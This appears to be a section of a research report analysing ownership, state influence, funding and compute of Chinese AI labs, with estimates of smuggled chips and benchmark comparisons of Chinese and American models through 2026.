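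The listings also complicate an open merger. In June 2026, Zhipu had a market value of about $95 billion and MiniMax about $17.7 billion (Jiang, 2026, *How DeepSeek's landmark funding cements founder's grip amid heated AI rivalry*). To combine the two, the state would have to compensate thousands of shareholders, many of them outside mainland China, or openly take their shares.

### How DeepSeek's fundraising ended

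Until 2026 DeepSeek had no outside investors, because Liang Wenfeng's hedge fund paid for its research. In June of that year DeepSeek raised about 50 billion yuan. Liang supplied about 20 billion himself, although there had been speculation that the state's chip fund would lead the round. Tencent put in about 10 billion and the battery maker CATL about 5 billion. Jiang's sources say Liang told investors that DeepSeek was interested only in making its models more intelligent.

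DeepSeek began a second funding round in July. According to Peng (2026), in *DeepSeek Raises $12B+, Manus Lands $500M After Its Meta Split*, news organisations were reporting by early October that it would raise at least $12 billion with Tencent's backing. The final amount was about 105.5 billion yuan, or nearly $16 billion. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* (2026) puts the company's value after the round at 615.5 billion yuan ($91.7 billion). Changes in the company register confirmed the investors in November, but the register doesn't include the price they paid, and DeepSeek has not commented on the amount.

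The Information's *Behind DeepSeek's $16 Billion Funding* reported that some of China's most powerful state-backed institutions had joined the round. Zhidongxi, a Chinese technology site, relayed the article's details. State-owned investors supplied 27% of the money, up from 2% in the June round, and about 19% of the two rounds combined. Technology companies supplied about 42%. DeepSeek doubled its target partway through, partly because Nvidia's best chips were getting more expensive and partly to protect itself in case an AI bubble burst.

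Most of the state money came from companies under the central government. *DeepSeek，千亿融资落地* (Yang, 2026) reports that China Mobile and an arm of Citic Securities each supplied 7.65% of the investment partnership, and China Telecom 2.87%. A fund linked to the insurer China Life added 4.78%. The Party appoints managers at these companies, but the companies also have their own reasons to invest. The telephone operators, for example, sell cloud services and could offer DeepSeek's models to their customers.

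The 27% is the state investors' share of the round. The new investors together own about 17% of DeepSeek, so the state investors among them own a little under 5% of the company. The state's small stake from June brings its total to about 5%.

Even that 5% gives the investors little voting power, because they are limited partners, who provide money but don't decide how the partnership votes. The general partner, a company 99% owned by Liang, decides that (Liu, 2026, *DeepSeek千亿融资落地？*). Liang's economic interest was 81.6% before the second round and would now be about two-thirds if he bought no new shares.

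The exception is the National AI Industry Investment Fund, a central government fund that invested about 1 billion yuan in June. Eastmoney's *DeepSeek首轮融资落地 腾讯、宁德时代、国家人工智能产业基金悉数入股* (2026) reported in July that the register lists the fund as a direct shareholder of DeepSeek with about 0.28%. According to WireScreen, this was the only outside stake with voting rights.

The fund has probably increased its direct stake since then. DeepSeek's registered capital rose by 3.47 million yuan in November, and the new partnership accounts for 3.44 million of that. The remainder is 0.16% of the company, worth about 1 billion yuan at the new valuation, which matches Zhidongxi's report that the fund invested another 1 billion. If the remainder belongs to the fund, its total stake is now about 0.4%. That is far too little to outvote Liang, although a direct shareholder may have information or veto rights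 that don't appear in a register.

Liang seems to have had the stronger position in the negotiations. Yang's sources say that DeepSeek vetted the investors, gave them little information and refused nearly all requests for better terms. One state investor stayed out because its own rules barred it from investing through such a structure. It could have asked its superiors to press DeepSeek for an exception, but if it did, DeepSeek did not grant one.

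Some investors, however, may be counting on state support. Alvin Graylin, writing for the Center for China Analysis in July, attributed DeepSeek's valuation to its brand as a national champion and the expectation that the state would underwrite its long-term success. If he is right, officials could influence the company even without owning shares, by casting doubt on that support.

### Alibaba and ByteDance

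Alibaba and ByteDance can fund AI research with money from their other businesses, so they depend less on outside investors. Alibaba is publicly traded in New York and Hong Kong. ByteDance is private and belongs mostly to international investors, its founders and its employees.

State shareholdings in ByteDance are tiny but unusually direct. Reuters reported in 2021 that a state-backed company had taken 1% of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and a seat on its board. ByteDance said the subsidiary covered only some of its video and information platforms in China. The board seat may give officials more influence than Moonshot's 18 government bodies have, because a director can speak at meetings and see internal documents. That influence is probably greatest over content, which the licences cover, and there is no sign that it extends to which models ByteDance trains.

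| Company | Who controls it | State's known share | Largest outside technology investors |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Liang Wenfeng | About 5%, nearly all without votes | Tencent and CATL |
| Moonshot | Yang Zhilin | 18.1% of the Beijing company, through funds | Alibaba and Tencent |
| Zhipu | Eight shareholders acting together | 4.9%, plus Tsinghua University's 3.5% | Tencent, Ant and Meituan |
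| MiniMax | Yan Junjie, through extra votes | No figure from WireScreen | Alibaba and Tencent |
| Alibaba | Its management, as a public company | Small stakes in some subsidiaries | Not applicable |
| ByteDance | Its founder | 1% of one subsidiary, with a board seat | Not applicable |

These holdings all count as funding on the five-degree scale of state coordination. *China's drive toward self-reliance*, by MERICS, a German research institute on China, finds that model developers get less direct state support than chipmakers. DeepSeek's second funding round weakens that contrast, but most of the money came from private sources.

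State ownership can also drive away customers. Graylin found that central and local governments both want shares in start-ups, but companies with plans abroad often resist because foreign buyers distrust state-owned suppliers. This resistance matters more as the companies expand, because Chinese customers pay little for text models and a growing share of the labs' revenue comes from abroad.

### Competition for customers and staff

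ByteDance cut the price of its Doubao model by 99% in May 2024, and Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent followed within days. Two years later, DeepSeek permanently cut the price of V4-Pro by 75%. *Forged in a Knife Fight* (Lin, 2026) describes these price wars as a form of *neijuan*, or "involution", in which companies compete so hard that hardly anyone makes a profit. A state that had merged the companies, or could easily coordinate them, would have little reason to let them undercut each other like this.

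Companies also recruit each other's researchers, sometimes with offers worth millions. Some researchers leave to start their own companies. In October, Peng reported that Hu Han, a former core engineer on Tencent's Hunyuan models, was raising money for a start-up. These moves spread researchers over more companies, whereas in *AI 2027* the best researchers gradually join a single collective.

Local governments contribute to the rivalry. Lin counts more than thirty provincial-level governments that fund AI companies, including some companies in other provinces. Anhui's government says in its AI plan that it is investing because of competition with other regions. According to Graylin, superiors judge local leaders on innovation as well as jobs, the tax base and social stability.

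Lin concludes that market forces drive Chinese AI as much as the state does. He also grants that Beijing can legally compel companies to do what it wants. The price wars are therefore strong evidence that the companies make their own commercial decisions today, but much weaker evidence of what would happen in a crisis.

The industry may become more concentrated without an order from Beijing. Graylin saw far fewer models at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in 2026 than the 100 or more on show a year earlier. If small companies fail and investors put their money into the leaders, DeepSeek could get a much larger share of the chips. That outcome should count as a success for a forecast of centralisation only if the forecast allowed for market consolidation.

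### What the labs share

Tencent has a stake in all five independents, and Alibaba has invested in three of them. WireScreen also traced small personal holdings in DeepSeek to two of Tencent's founders. Investors can introduce companies to each other or discourage costly competition between them, but Tencent's investments have not ended the price wars.

Many leading figures in Chinese AI also have employers in common. Of the 52 whom The Wire China profiled in 2025, 16 had worked at Microsoft, most of them at its Beijing research laboratory, and five worked at Tsinghua. Ideas probably travel quickly among people with such connections, but they also do in Silicon Valley, where this isn't usually taken as evidence of a government project.

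Chinese labs share most of their research by publishing it. Both DeepSeek and OpenAI can study Moonshot's open models, whereas the companies in *AI 2027* share secrets only with one another. Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance also share some computing power by renting out chips through their cloud businesses. Yang reports that some of the internet companies that invested in DeepSeek plan to work with it, which is an ordinary reason for a corporate investment. None of these company records shows an order to give a rival unpublished methods, model weights or chips.

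The labs' models also behave differently. Zúñiga Bolívar (2026), in *Not a Monolith*, had models from DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Zhipu each write aggressive, cooperative and neutral strategies for a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players can cooperate or betray each other. He then simulated small populations in which successful strategies spread. Aggressive strategies took over in 1% of runs with Alibaba's model and 9% with DeepSeek's. The average was 5% for both Chinese and Western models, so the Chinese models differed more from each other than the Chinese average did from the Western one.

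The study is only weak evidence of how the labs are organised, because one company can train models that behave very differently by using different data, and independent companies can build similar models. The wording of the task mattered more than the choice of laboratory. When Zhipu's model revised its own strategies, aggressive ones took over in 23% of the runs, at least 14 percentage points more than without revision. The study does give good reason not to generalise from one Chinese model to the others, but share registers are much better evidence of who runs the companies.

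### The House report on state support

In November 2026, two US House committees reached a different conclusion about the labs. Their Republican chairmen, John Moolenaar and Andrew Garbarino, warn that Chinese developers increasingly "answer to Beijing". According to the House Select Committee on China's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026), the investigation began in April and concerned how American companies use Chinese open-weight models.

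The committees requested documents from the American companies Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor. They also received classified briefings, talked to AI developers and security executives, and held closed meetings with federal agencies and researchers. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports that none of the three immediately responded to a request for comment.

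This design is good for finding out why American companies choose Chinese models. The committees found that the main reasons were price, the freedom to adapt the models, and performance close to the best. The design is less useful for finding out who makes decisions inside DeepSeek or Zhipu, because Airbnb's files don't contain that information. For the Chinese side, the committees had to rely on public documents, procurement records and intelligence. One annex is classified, so outsiders can't judge how much it adds.

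The House Homeland Security Committee and its partner committee name three sources of state support: state investment funds, state-owned shareholders and subsidised compute. An annex covers this support separately. Company registers confirm the first two, and cities' compute vouchers are an example of the third. The committees also point to a State Council instruction that Chinese open-source AI should gain "international influence". They quote state academy researchers on combining cheap technology exports with "high-stickiness ecosystem binding", which means making it hard for foreign customers to leave.

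The committees infer from this that Chinese labs are deliberately bearing heavy losses to make the world dependent on their models. The quotations show that some people in the Chinese state think this way, but not that the labs set their prices for that reason. The price wars Lin describes are a simpler explanation, since ByteDance started by undercutting Chinese competitors at home. State money also makes up only part of the funding, about 19% at DeepSeek, which is less than half of what technology companies provided.

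*Two Loops* (2026), from the US-China commission that advises Congress (USCC), also describes sustained state support for Chinese AI. But it leaves open whether China relies on open models and rapid adoption by choice or because export controls left it few alternatives.

The committees also point out that recent licences require some large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements. They read this as the second stage of the plan, in which China starts to profit from dependence. But a loss-making start-up that wants to list its shares would also have reason to charge its biggest customers.

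### Zhipu and the military

According to the House report's annex on Zhipu, people associated with a Chinese military cyber intelligence unit visited the company's Beijing headquarters several times, most recently in August 2026. IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026) reports that the committees have "moderate confidence" that the visits indicate a channel between the unit and Zhipu. The committees do not say what the visitors discussed.

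The visits are reported as fact, but the channel is inferred from them. The visitors could have been testing a product, negotiating a contract or giving instructions. A sales meeting would make the military a customer, whereas regular instructions about what to train would make Zhipu part of a state project. Repeated visits are unlikely to have been accidental, but their number doesn't show what they were for.

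The committees also cite procurement notices that name several companies' models:

- In October 2024 the military wanted Zhipu's GLM models for an office network, where staff could adapt them.
- In January 2026 it looked for servers for a command system that could run both DeepSeek's models and Alibaba's Qwen.
- In July 2026 it specified DeepSeek for a cyber training facility, with functions for "intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration".

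A notice records what the military wants to buy, and the committees identify no live operation in which it used DeepSeek. The developers may not have been involved, because a contractor can download and install an open-weight model without their help. Judging by the notices, the military seems to have been using the market much as other customers do. If the state had already chosen one national model, the command system would have had little need to run two competing ones.

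Seyfferth (2026), summarising a Bloomberg investigation, reports that four of Zhipu's founders once worked on a research project partly funded by an institute that MI5, Britain's domestic intelligence agency, links to Chinese intelligence. But university researchers often have several sponsors, and a past grant doesn't show who directs the company now. An earlier House report, which CyberScoop covered, noted DeepSeek's membership of a state-sponsored technology corridor in Hangzhou. Such zones exist to attract companies, so membership is weak evidence of control.

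The US Commerce Department had already restricted exports to Zhipu in January 2025, and the company said then that the decision had no factual basis. Alibaba and Tencent are lobbying against their inclusion on American lists, which Graylin says they consider unjustified. One would expect these denials whether or not the accusations are true.

### Managed pluralism or latent control

The records fit two accounts of the Chinese state's role. In the first, managed pluralism, officials set goals and limits but want several companies to compete, because competition produces better models and spreads the risk of failure. In the second, latent control, the companies are independent only as long as the Party has no reason to command them. Under either account, the companies would have different owners, fight price wars and poach each other's staff when they aren't in conflict with the state. The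 accounts differ on what happens when the state wants something that a company doesn't.

In July 2026, Chinese technology companies declined to meet a visiting group of advisers to the US Congress. Razdan (2026) reports in *Chinese tech firms' 'snub' to US Congress advisers highlights growing AI caution* that observers took this as a sign of Beijing's new caution. It is hard to tell whether officials told the companies to refuse or the companies decided to themselves. The visit came just as the United States was accusing Moonshot of misusing Anthropic's models, so each company had good reason of its own to stay away.

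In September, the Chinese internet regulator was reportedly investigating DeepSeek and Moonshot over data that may have reached Anthropic (Stan, 2026, *China is investigating the AI labs Anthropic named*). The investigation shows that officials can demand answers from both companies. It also suggests that officials didn't already know what the labs were sending abroad, which would be strange if the state were running the labs.

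Managed pluralism describes how the companies operate now better than latent control does. DeepSeek turned away investors and kept state companies from voting, and lab leaders told Graylin in July that nobody in government had pressed them to close their models. The strongest evidence for latent control comes from orders that stopped something, such as the sale of Manus. The Party's power to forbid is well established, but whether it can make a private lab produce a better model is untested. Directing research is harder than blocking a sale, which takes one decision, because it requires the cooperation of people who could work slowly or resign.

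Some future events would help to separate the two accounts:

| Event | What it would suggest |
|---|---|
| A lab refuses a clear official request and keeps its funding and licences | Managed pluralism, with real limits on the state |
| Officials offer chips to any lab that meets a published standard | Managed pluralism |
| Several labs stop publishing weights in the same month, at a commercial cost | Latent control, unless a published rule explains it |
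| A state investor with hardly any votes gets a founder replaced | Latent control |
| A lab has to give a rival its unpublished methods or its chips | Latent control that the state has begun to use |

DeepSeek may soon provide better evidence. Zheng (2026) reports in *DeepSeek第二轮融资落地！31家出资方都是谁？* that it has hired Citic Securities to prepare a listing in Shanghai, and Liu cites market reports that a prospectus will appear by the end of 2026. A prospectus would normally name the largest customers and disclose any special rights held by the national AI fund. If the fund can veto a change of strategy, for example, its 0.4% would give it more influence than Tencent gets from its entire non-voting investment.

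For forecasts, the two accounts differ mainly in how much warning they imply before a merger. Under managed pluralism, a merger would probably follow a period in which state investors gained votes and local governments lost influence. Under latent control, it could begin with a few meetings, and the share registers might not change for months afterwards.

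## Measurements of Chinese computing power and of the gap to American models

Company records don't show how many chips the Chinese labs can use or how good their models are, so forecasters rely on researchers who count chips and test models. Current estimates of China's share of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025 range from 5% to 13%, depending mostly on how much smugglers brought in. In most independent tests in 2026, the best Chinese models were four to eight months behind the best American ones. In *AI 2027*, China has 12% of the world's AI compute in mid-2026 and its best models are six months behind.

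### Estimates from sales and customs records

Epoch AI starts with the number of AI chips that Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei have supplied, then divides them among owners using company accounts, capital spending and analysts' estimates. It treats all mainland Chinese buyers as one group. At the end of 2025, this group owned just over 5% of the total computing power, a smaller share than before. Google owned about a quarter, or 5 million H100-equivalents. Huawei has overtaken Nvidia as China's largest source of compute by rated speed, which may differ from actual performance.

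A second method gives a higher figure. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, a page that collects its research, reports in October 2026 that about 10% of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in China and 72% in the United States. This estimate uses customs records and Chinese production, so it tracks where chips went, not who owns them. It may also include some smuggled chips. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of matching exports. Chinese buyers have little reason to hide such imports from Chinese customs, because selling the chips is legal in China.

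Chinese statistics allow a rough check of Epoch's figures. *China's AI compute centers* (Tao, 2025) cites an official total of 788 exaflops for June 2025 and a forecast by IDC, a market research company, of 1,037 exaflops for the end of that year. An exaflop is a billion billion calculations per second, and an H100 does about a thousandth of that at the same precision, so IDC's forecast equals a little over 1 million H100s. Epoch's figures imply that the chips China made or imported legally equal about 1.2 million H100s. The two totals may not cover the same chips, so the agreement could partly be luck.

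Lists of known data centres are less useful for estimating a national share. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats Chinese figures from such a list as lower bounds because they include only verified systems and China discloses little. Tao also quotes an earlier Epoch estimate of 15% for China, which shows how much the estimated share depends on the method and the date.

China's own factories are unlikely to raise its share soon. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps only 1% as much in 2028 if it can't get foreign memory. The 2028 figure comes from two disadvantages multiplied together: Epoch AI expects Nvidia to have 11 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need, and to get 9 times as much computing power from each gigabyte. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of memory,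 it would produce only about 11% as much computing power as Nvidia.

### Smuggled chips

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. That is about 3% of world compute and roughly a third of China's. The 90% range is 290,000 to 1.6 million.

Epoch examined evidence from both ends of the chip-smuggling trade. Outside China, court cases and press investigations allege that almost 300,000 H100-equivalents went missing or were diverted. Epoch reduces this figure to allow for false or exaggerated allegations, then increases it to allow for undetected smuggling. It assumes that investigators have found about a quarter of the trade, but that the share could be anywhere from 10% to 80%. The resulting central estimate is 530,000 H100-equivalents.

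Journalists have interviewed dealers who sell banned chips inside China. Epoch multiplies the likely number of dealers in 2024 (38 to 150) by the number of chips each might sell in a year (about 200 to 12,000). Adding a similar calculation for 2025 and an allowance for buyers who bypass the dealers, it estimates a total of 700,000 chips. Epoch gives more weight to the evidence from outside China in its combined estimate, because the court cases contain specific quantities.

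Two cases make up almost 90% of the alleged total, and neither had been tried when Epoch published. In the larger one, American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of servers. They explicitly state that $510 million of servers reached China, but other passages in the indictment suggest that at least half of the servers did.

The estimate for smuggling in 2025 alone is 480,000 H100-equivalents. *AI 2027* assumes that smugglers bring in 450,000 in the year to mid-2026, so that part of the scenario looks realistic.

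### Megaspeed and South-East Asia

The other large case is Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore. It has acquired more than 136,000 Nvidia chips since 2023 for $4.6 billion to $4.8 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Placed Megaspeed on No-Sales List After Records Request* (2026). When Nvidia checked Megaspeed's sites, it found equipment equivalent to only about 86,000 chips. Epoch counts the missing 50,000 as about 111,000 H100-equivalents because most seem to be newer models. Their absence doesn't prove they are in China, and Epoch's calculation allows for the possibility that none are.

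In November 2026, Bloomberg found that Megaspeed had imported another $787 million of Nvidia chips after Nvidia said it had cut the company off in 2025 (Stanciuc, 2026, *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban*). At the prices in Epoch's table, that would buy about 50,000 H100-equivalents, or less than 3% of China's total. The imports matter more as evidence that Nvidia's own checks failed than for the computing power they added.

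On 23 November the US Commerce Department put Megaspeed and six other entities in Singapore, Thailand and Malaysia on its trade blacklist. It cited a "significant risk" that they were or would become involved in diverting chips, according to ChinaTechNews' *US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central to Nvidia crisis* (2026). This is a weaker claim than that they had diverted chips. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

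Three days later, the Financial Times reported that Nvidia had told manufacturers to stop shipping servers with its chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia. Companies such as Dell and Supermicro told their customers about the halt, and it was unclear how long it would last (carried by The Straits Times in *Nvidia halts server shipments to four South-east Asian countries, including Singapore*, 2026). New American restrictions had taken effect the week before. The halt could reduce both smuggling and legal rentals, but it would not affect chips already in the region.

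### Chips rented abroad

Chinese companies also rent chips in foreign data centres, which American rules generally allowed as of April 2026. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, a post from May 2026, puts the amount between 670,000 and 9 million H100-equivalents. American cloud companies own about 16 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold since 2022 and don't publish how much they rent to Chinese customers. The upper figure would mean that China uses 45% of the world's AI compute, which is hardly plausible, but no public data rule out several million.

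Nvidia has reportedly told foreign cloud companies to earn at least 51% of their revenue outside China (Udinmwen (2026), in *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits*). The rule suggests that Chinese customers are important to these companies, and a company could comply while still earning nearly half its revenue from them.

A Chinese lab can train a model just as well on chips rented abroad as on its own. But the Chinese government can't move chips from Malaysia to a guarded site at home, and the American government can try to cut off access to them. Forecasts of centralisation should therefore give rented compute less weight than compute inside China.

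### The largest sites

Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, is the best-documented large AI site in China. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates its capacity from satellite images, cooling equipment, company statements and the chips available to Huawei. By that estimate, the site had 81,000 H100-equivalents in August 2026 and used 170 megawatts for its computers. Another building is due to open in late December, which should bring the total to 104,000. That would be less than a tenth of the capacity of Colossus 2, the SpaceX site in Tennessee that Epoch ranks as the world's largest.

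Other Chinese sites may be bigger than outsiders realise. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* examines the delivery company Meituan's claim to have trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese chips. If the chips are about as fast as Huawei's 910C, the cluster has the computing power of roughly 20,000 H100s.

In *AI 2027*, the fictional CDZ has 2 million H100-equivalents by February 2027, about 25 times as many as Horinger had in August. At Horinger's efficiency, a site that size would need more than 4 gigawatts for its computers alone. Satellite images would probably reveal it, though they might not show which lab was using it. Construction also takes longer than in the scenario. Workers began clearing land at Horinger in October 2023, and the first building opened in June 2025. Epoch finds that a building there takes about two years from the start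 of work on its shell to full operation.

The Horinger campus belongs to one company and holds less than 5% of the compute in China. There is no sign that researchers from rival labs have moved there. According to one report, the campus could eventually grow to 50 buildings. That would make it look more like the CDZ from above, but a commercial cloud could also grow that large.

China's national computing network spreads chips across many sites. By 2023, a year after the programme began, the country had 633 large data centres and 14 national supercomputing centres (Hanso 2025, *More than Meets the AI*). An experimental network launched in December 2025 links 40 cities. Introl's *China's 1,243-Mile AI Supercomputer* repeats the claim that this network achieves 98% of the efficiency of a single data centre. If that held for training a frontier model, China could pool its compute without building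 a CDZ, and a forecaster watching for one giant site would miss the change. But Introl sells data-centre services, and a general efficiency figure doesn't show that the network can handle such a training run.

### What pooling would achieve with the real figures

Epoch's estimates imply a world total of about 22 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. The last column of the table shows what a Chinese project would have if it used half of the country's compute, as the collective in *AI 2027* does in mid-2026.

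| What counts as Chinese compute | H100-equivalents | Share of world | Half of it in one project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal imports and Chinese chips | 1.2 million | 5.5% | 0.6 million |
| The same plus smuggled chips, low estimate | 1.5 million | 7% | 0.7 million |
| The same plus smuggled chips, central estimate | 1.9 million | 8.5% | 0.9 million |
| The same plus smuggled chips, high estimate | 2.8 million | 13% | 1.4 million |
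| Central estimate plus the lowest estimate of rented chips | 2.5 million | 11.5% | 1.3 million, some of it abroad |
| *AI 2027*, mid-2026 | 3 million | 12% | 1.5 million |

The scenario's number of Chinese chips is closer to the measured one than the percentages suggest. Its figures for mid-2025 and mid-2026 imply about 2.1 million units at the end of 2025, compared with a measured 1.9 million. The bigger difference is in the rest of the world, which seems to have bought chips faster than the scenario assumes. But *AI 2027* and Epoch convert newer chips differently, so gaps of 10% or 20% mean little.

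Real Chinese AI projects are much smaller than DeepCent. Huxiu's *中国模型全部跌出前10，中美的AI差距又拉大了？* (2026) cites an estimate that a leading American lab has the equivalent of 1.8 million Nvidia B300 chips, more than 36 times as many as DeepSeek. By that estimate, DeepSeek has the equivalent of at most 50,000 B300s, or about 125,000 H100s, which is a twelfth of what DeepCent's collective has in mid-2026. Alibaba and ByteDance probably have more chips than DeepSeek because both run large clouds, but they need many of them for customers.

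With these figures, a training run that took the American lab ten days would take DeepSeek about a year. If China pooled all the chips it had at the end of 2025, including the smuggled ones, the run would take about 24 days. With half of them, it would take about seven weeks. A merger would therefore help China far more than any realistic increase in smuggling. Even after a merger, China would have less than 40% of the compute Google owned at the time, though Google rents much of it to others.

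### Tests of the gap between models

Epoch AI combines many tests into one index of AI models' ability. Every model at the top of the index since 2023 has been American. Epoch AI calculates that Chinese models have reached the same level seven months later on average, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months. It also finds that the best open-weight models, many of them Chinese, have been four months behind the best closed models since January 2026.

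The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body, runs its own tests and analyzes the results with a statistical method from school exams. The method assigns each model an ability *θ* and each task a difficulty *δ*, and the chance that the model solves the task is 1/(1 + e^(*δ* − *θ*)). A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty therefore solves it half the time. CAISI finds the values that best fit all the results, gives equal weight to five subject areas, and checks when an American model first reached the same ability as the model being tested.

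CAISI (2026) found that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind American models. In DeepSeek's own tests, it matched American models released only two months earlier. V4 Pro and the American models score almost the same on competition mathematics, where V4 Pro gets 96% or 97%. But on PortBench, an unpublished CAISI test in which a model rewrites a program in another language, V4 Pro scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. CAISI chose its tests before it saw the results, so it didn't select the ones on which DeepSeek did badly.

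The next Chinese model, Zhipu's GLM-5.2, did better. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model, released in June, was about as capable as GPT-5.2 from December 2025 and matched Claude Opus 4.6 from February 2026 in hacking skills. That is a lag of six months overall and four in hacking, but in Zhipu's own coding tests it matched Claude versions from April and May.

Britain's AI Security Institute also found a lag of about four months for GLM-5.2 on 70 narrow hacking tasks. The lag was nearly seven months on a long simulated attack, Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 465*. For most of 2025, the institute had put open models six to ten months behind, according to NDTV.

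### Why some measures show near parity

In July 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3 seemed to have closed the gap with American models. It tied with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in the general text ranking on Arena, a site where people compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one (Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026)). Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S.* reports that Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute said China had caught up.

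Arena measures which answers people like, and most people don't ask questions that only the best model can answer. In late November the top Google model had 1,527 points and Kimi K3, the highest-ranked Chinese model, had 1,488, according to ITHome's *AI大模型周榜* (2026). Under the usual Elo formula, a 39-point lead means voters prefer the leader about 56% of the time. Claude Fable 5.2, which leads a major index of test results, ranked seventh on Arena.

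The small gap in Stanford's AI Index 2026 also comes from Arena, according to *US vs China*, an unsigned online dashboard. The dashboard quotes the index as putting the gap at 2.7 percentage points, down from between 17.5 and 31.6 in early 2023. Bloomberg Intelligence used the LiveBench ranking and found a gap of 6% in June 2026, compared with an average of 10% to 15% over the previous year (ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026)). Neither percentage measures the lag in months, and a gap of 3% on an easy test can represent a year of progress if the last few questions are hard.

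K3 looked much weaker on difficult tasks. For their *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), the British and American institutes UK AISI and CAISI asked models to exploit 41 real software flaws. K3 never ran its own code on the target, the most serious kind of attack, while the best American models did so for 20 flaws on average. In a simulated attack on a company network, K3 completed 17 of 32 steps on average, and the best American models completed 28.5. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Kimi K3*, estimated that K3 was at least four months behind and probably six. He thought its test scores overstated how useful it was, partly because they came from runs at maximum effort.

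The measured gap also depends on the rule for converting scores into months. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by scaling01, describes three options: dating the Chinese model's level by the strongest American model it beats, by the weakest one it fails to beat, or by a smooth line through all the American results. On one index, K3, released in mid-July, beat Claude Opus 4.8, released in May, but not Claude Fable 5, released in June. It was about two months behind by the first rule and five weeks behind by the second. A smooth line avoids this arbitrary choice but can hide a sudden change.

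The starting date is also open to dispute. Selected organisations had access to a stronger version of Fable 5 in early April, two months before the public release (Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk says that China will have a Fable 5-class AI model* (2026)). Counting from April would lengthen the lag by two months. The earlier date is better for a scenario in which an American lab uses its best model internally, as OpenBrain does.

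Changing the tests can greatly change the measured gap between models. On 27 October 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that ranks models, revised its index so that 60% of the score came from tests with private questions or answers. The revision widened the gap between the best closed and open-weight models from 3 points to 12, although the models were the same. Developers can prepare a model for public questions, deliberately or by accident, but not easily for private ones.

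Six weeks later, the gap between the best American and Chinese models on the new index had grown from 12 points to 18. Huxiu reports that on 8 December Claude Fable 5.2 led with 65 points, while MiniMax-M4, the best Chinese model, was twelfth with 47. The tests hadn't changed, so the increase reflects new models. January's gap of 4 points was on an older version of the index, so the rise from 4 to 18 exaggerates how far China has fallen behind.

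TMTPost's *美国大模型为何再度领先？* (2026) attributes the widening gap to China's shortage of compute, fewer opportunities for distillation, and the American labs' use of AI in their own research. Huxiu adds that the share of Anthropic's research and development led by Claude has risen from under 1% to 26%. If this use of AI speeds up progress, a six-month lag will mean a larger difference in ability than it used to.

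| Measure | Chinese model | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's index | All leading models since 2023 | 7 months on average, from 4 to 14 |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | About 8 months |
| DeepSeek's own tests | DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | About 2 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | 6 months overall, 4 in cyber |
| Arena votes | Kimi K3, July 2026 | Tied with GPT-5.6 Sol |
| Mowshowitz | Kimi K3, July 2026 | At least 4 months, probably 6 |
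| Artificial Analysis, private tests added | MiniMax-M4, December 2026 | 18 points |

For most purposes, the tests by CAISI and the British institute are the best evidence, because they include unpublished or long tasks and the testers don't sell models. They suggest that the Chinese models of spring and summer 2026 lagged American ones by four to eight months. CAISI belongs to the US government, which has its own interest in the race, but Epoch's average of seven months falls in the same range. The December ranking suggests that the lag may have grown since, but converting its 18-point gap into months would require knowing when an American model would first have scored 47.

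### Tang Jie's forecast

Chinese researchers were pessimistic about the gap at the start of 2026. At the AGI-Next conference in January, Justin Lin, who led Alibaba's Qwen models, gave a Chinese company less than a 20% chance of overtaking OpenAI or Anthropic within three to five years. Zhipu's founder, Tang Jie, warned that the gap might be widening. Executives there described American computing infrastructure as 10 to 100 times larger than China's, according to The Decoder's *Chinese AI industry admits US remains ahead for now*.

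By June, Tang was more optimistic. Elon Musk predicted on X that China would have a model as good as Claude Fable 5 "probably" in the first quarter of 2027, and Tang replied that it "won't take that long". In *Is China AI ready to match Anthropic's Fable 5?*, Shen took this to mean before the end of 2026. The exchange was about Fable 5, though people sometimes describe it as a forecast about Claude Mythos because Fable 5 is the restricted public version of Mythos 5.

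Whether Tang was right depends on the test. Kimi K3 ranked above Fable 5 for front-end coding on Arena in July, a month after his reply. In August, Zhipu said that its GLM-5.3 had matched Mythos 5 in cybersecurity, according to a Wall Street Journal article republished by To Vima. But earlier Chinese models were well behind in independent tests. On the 41 software flaws, CAISI had scored Mythos Preview at 57% and GLM-5.2 at 21%, and K3 reached 32% in July. GLM-5.3 would have needed a very large improvement in a few weeks to match Mythos.

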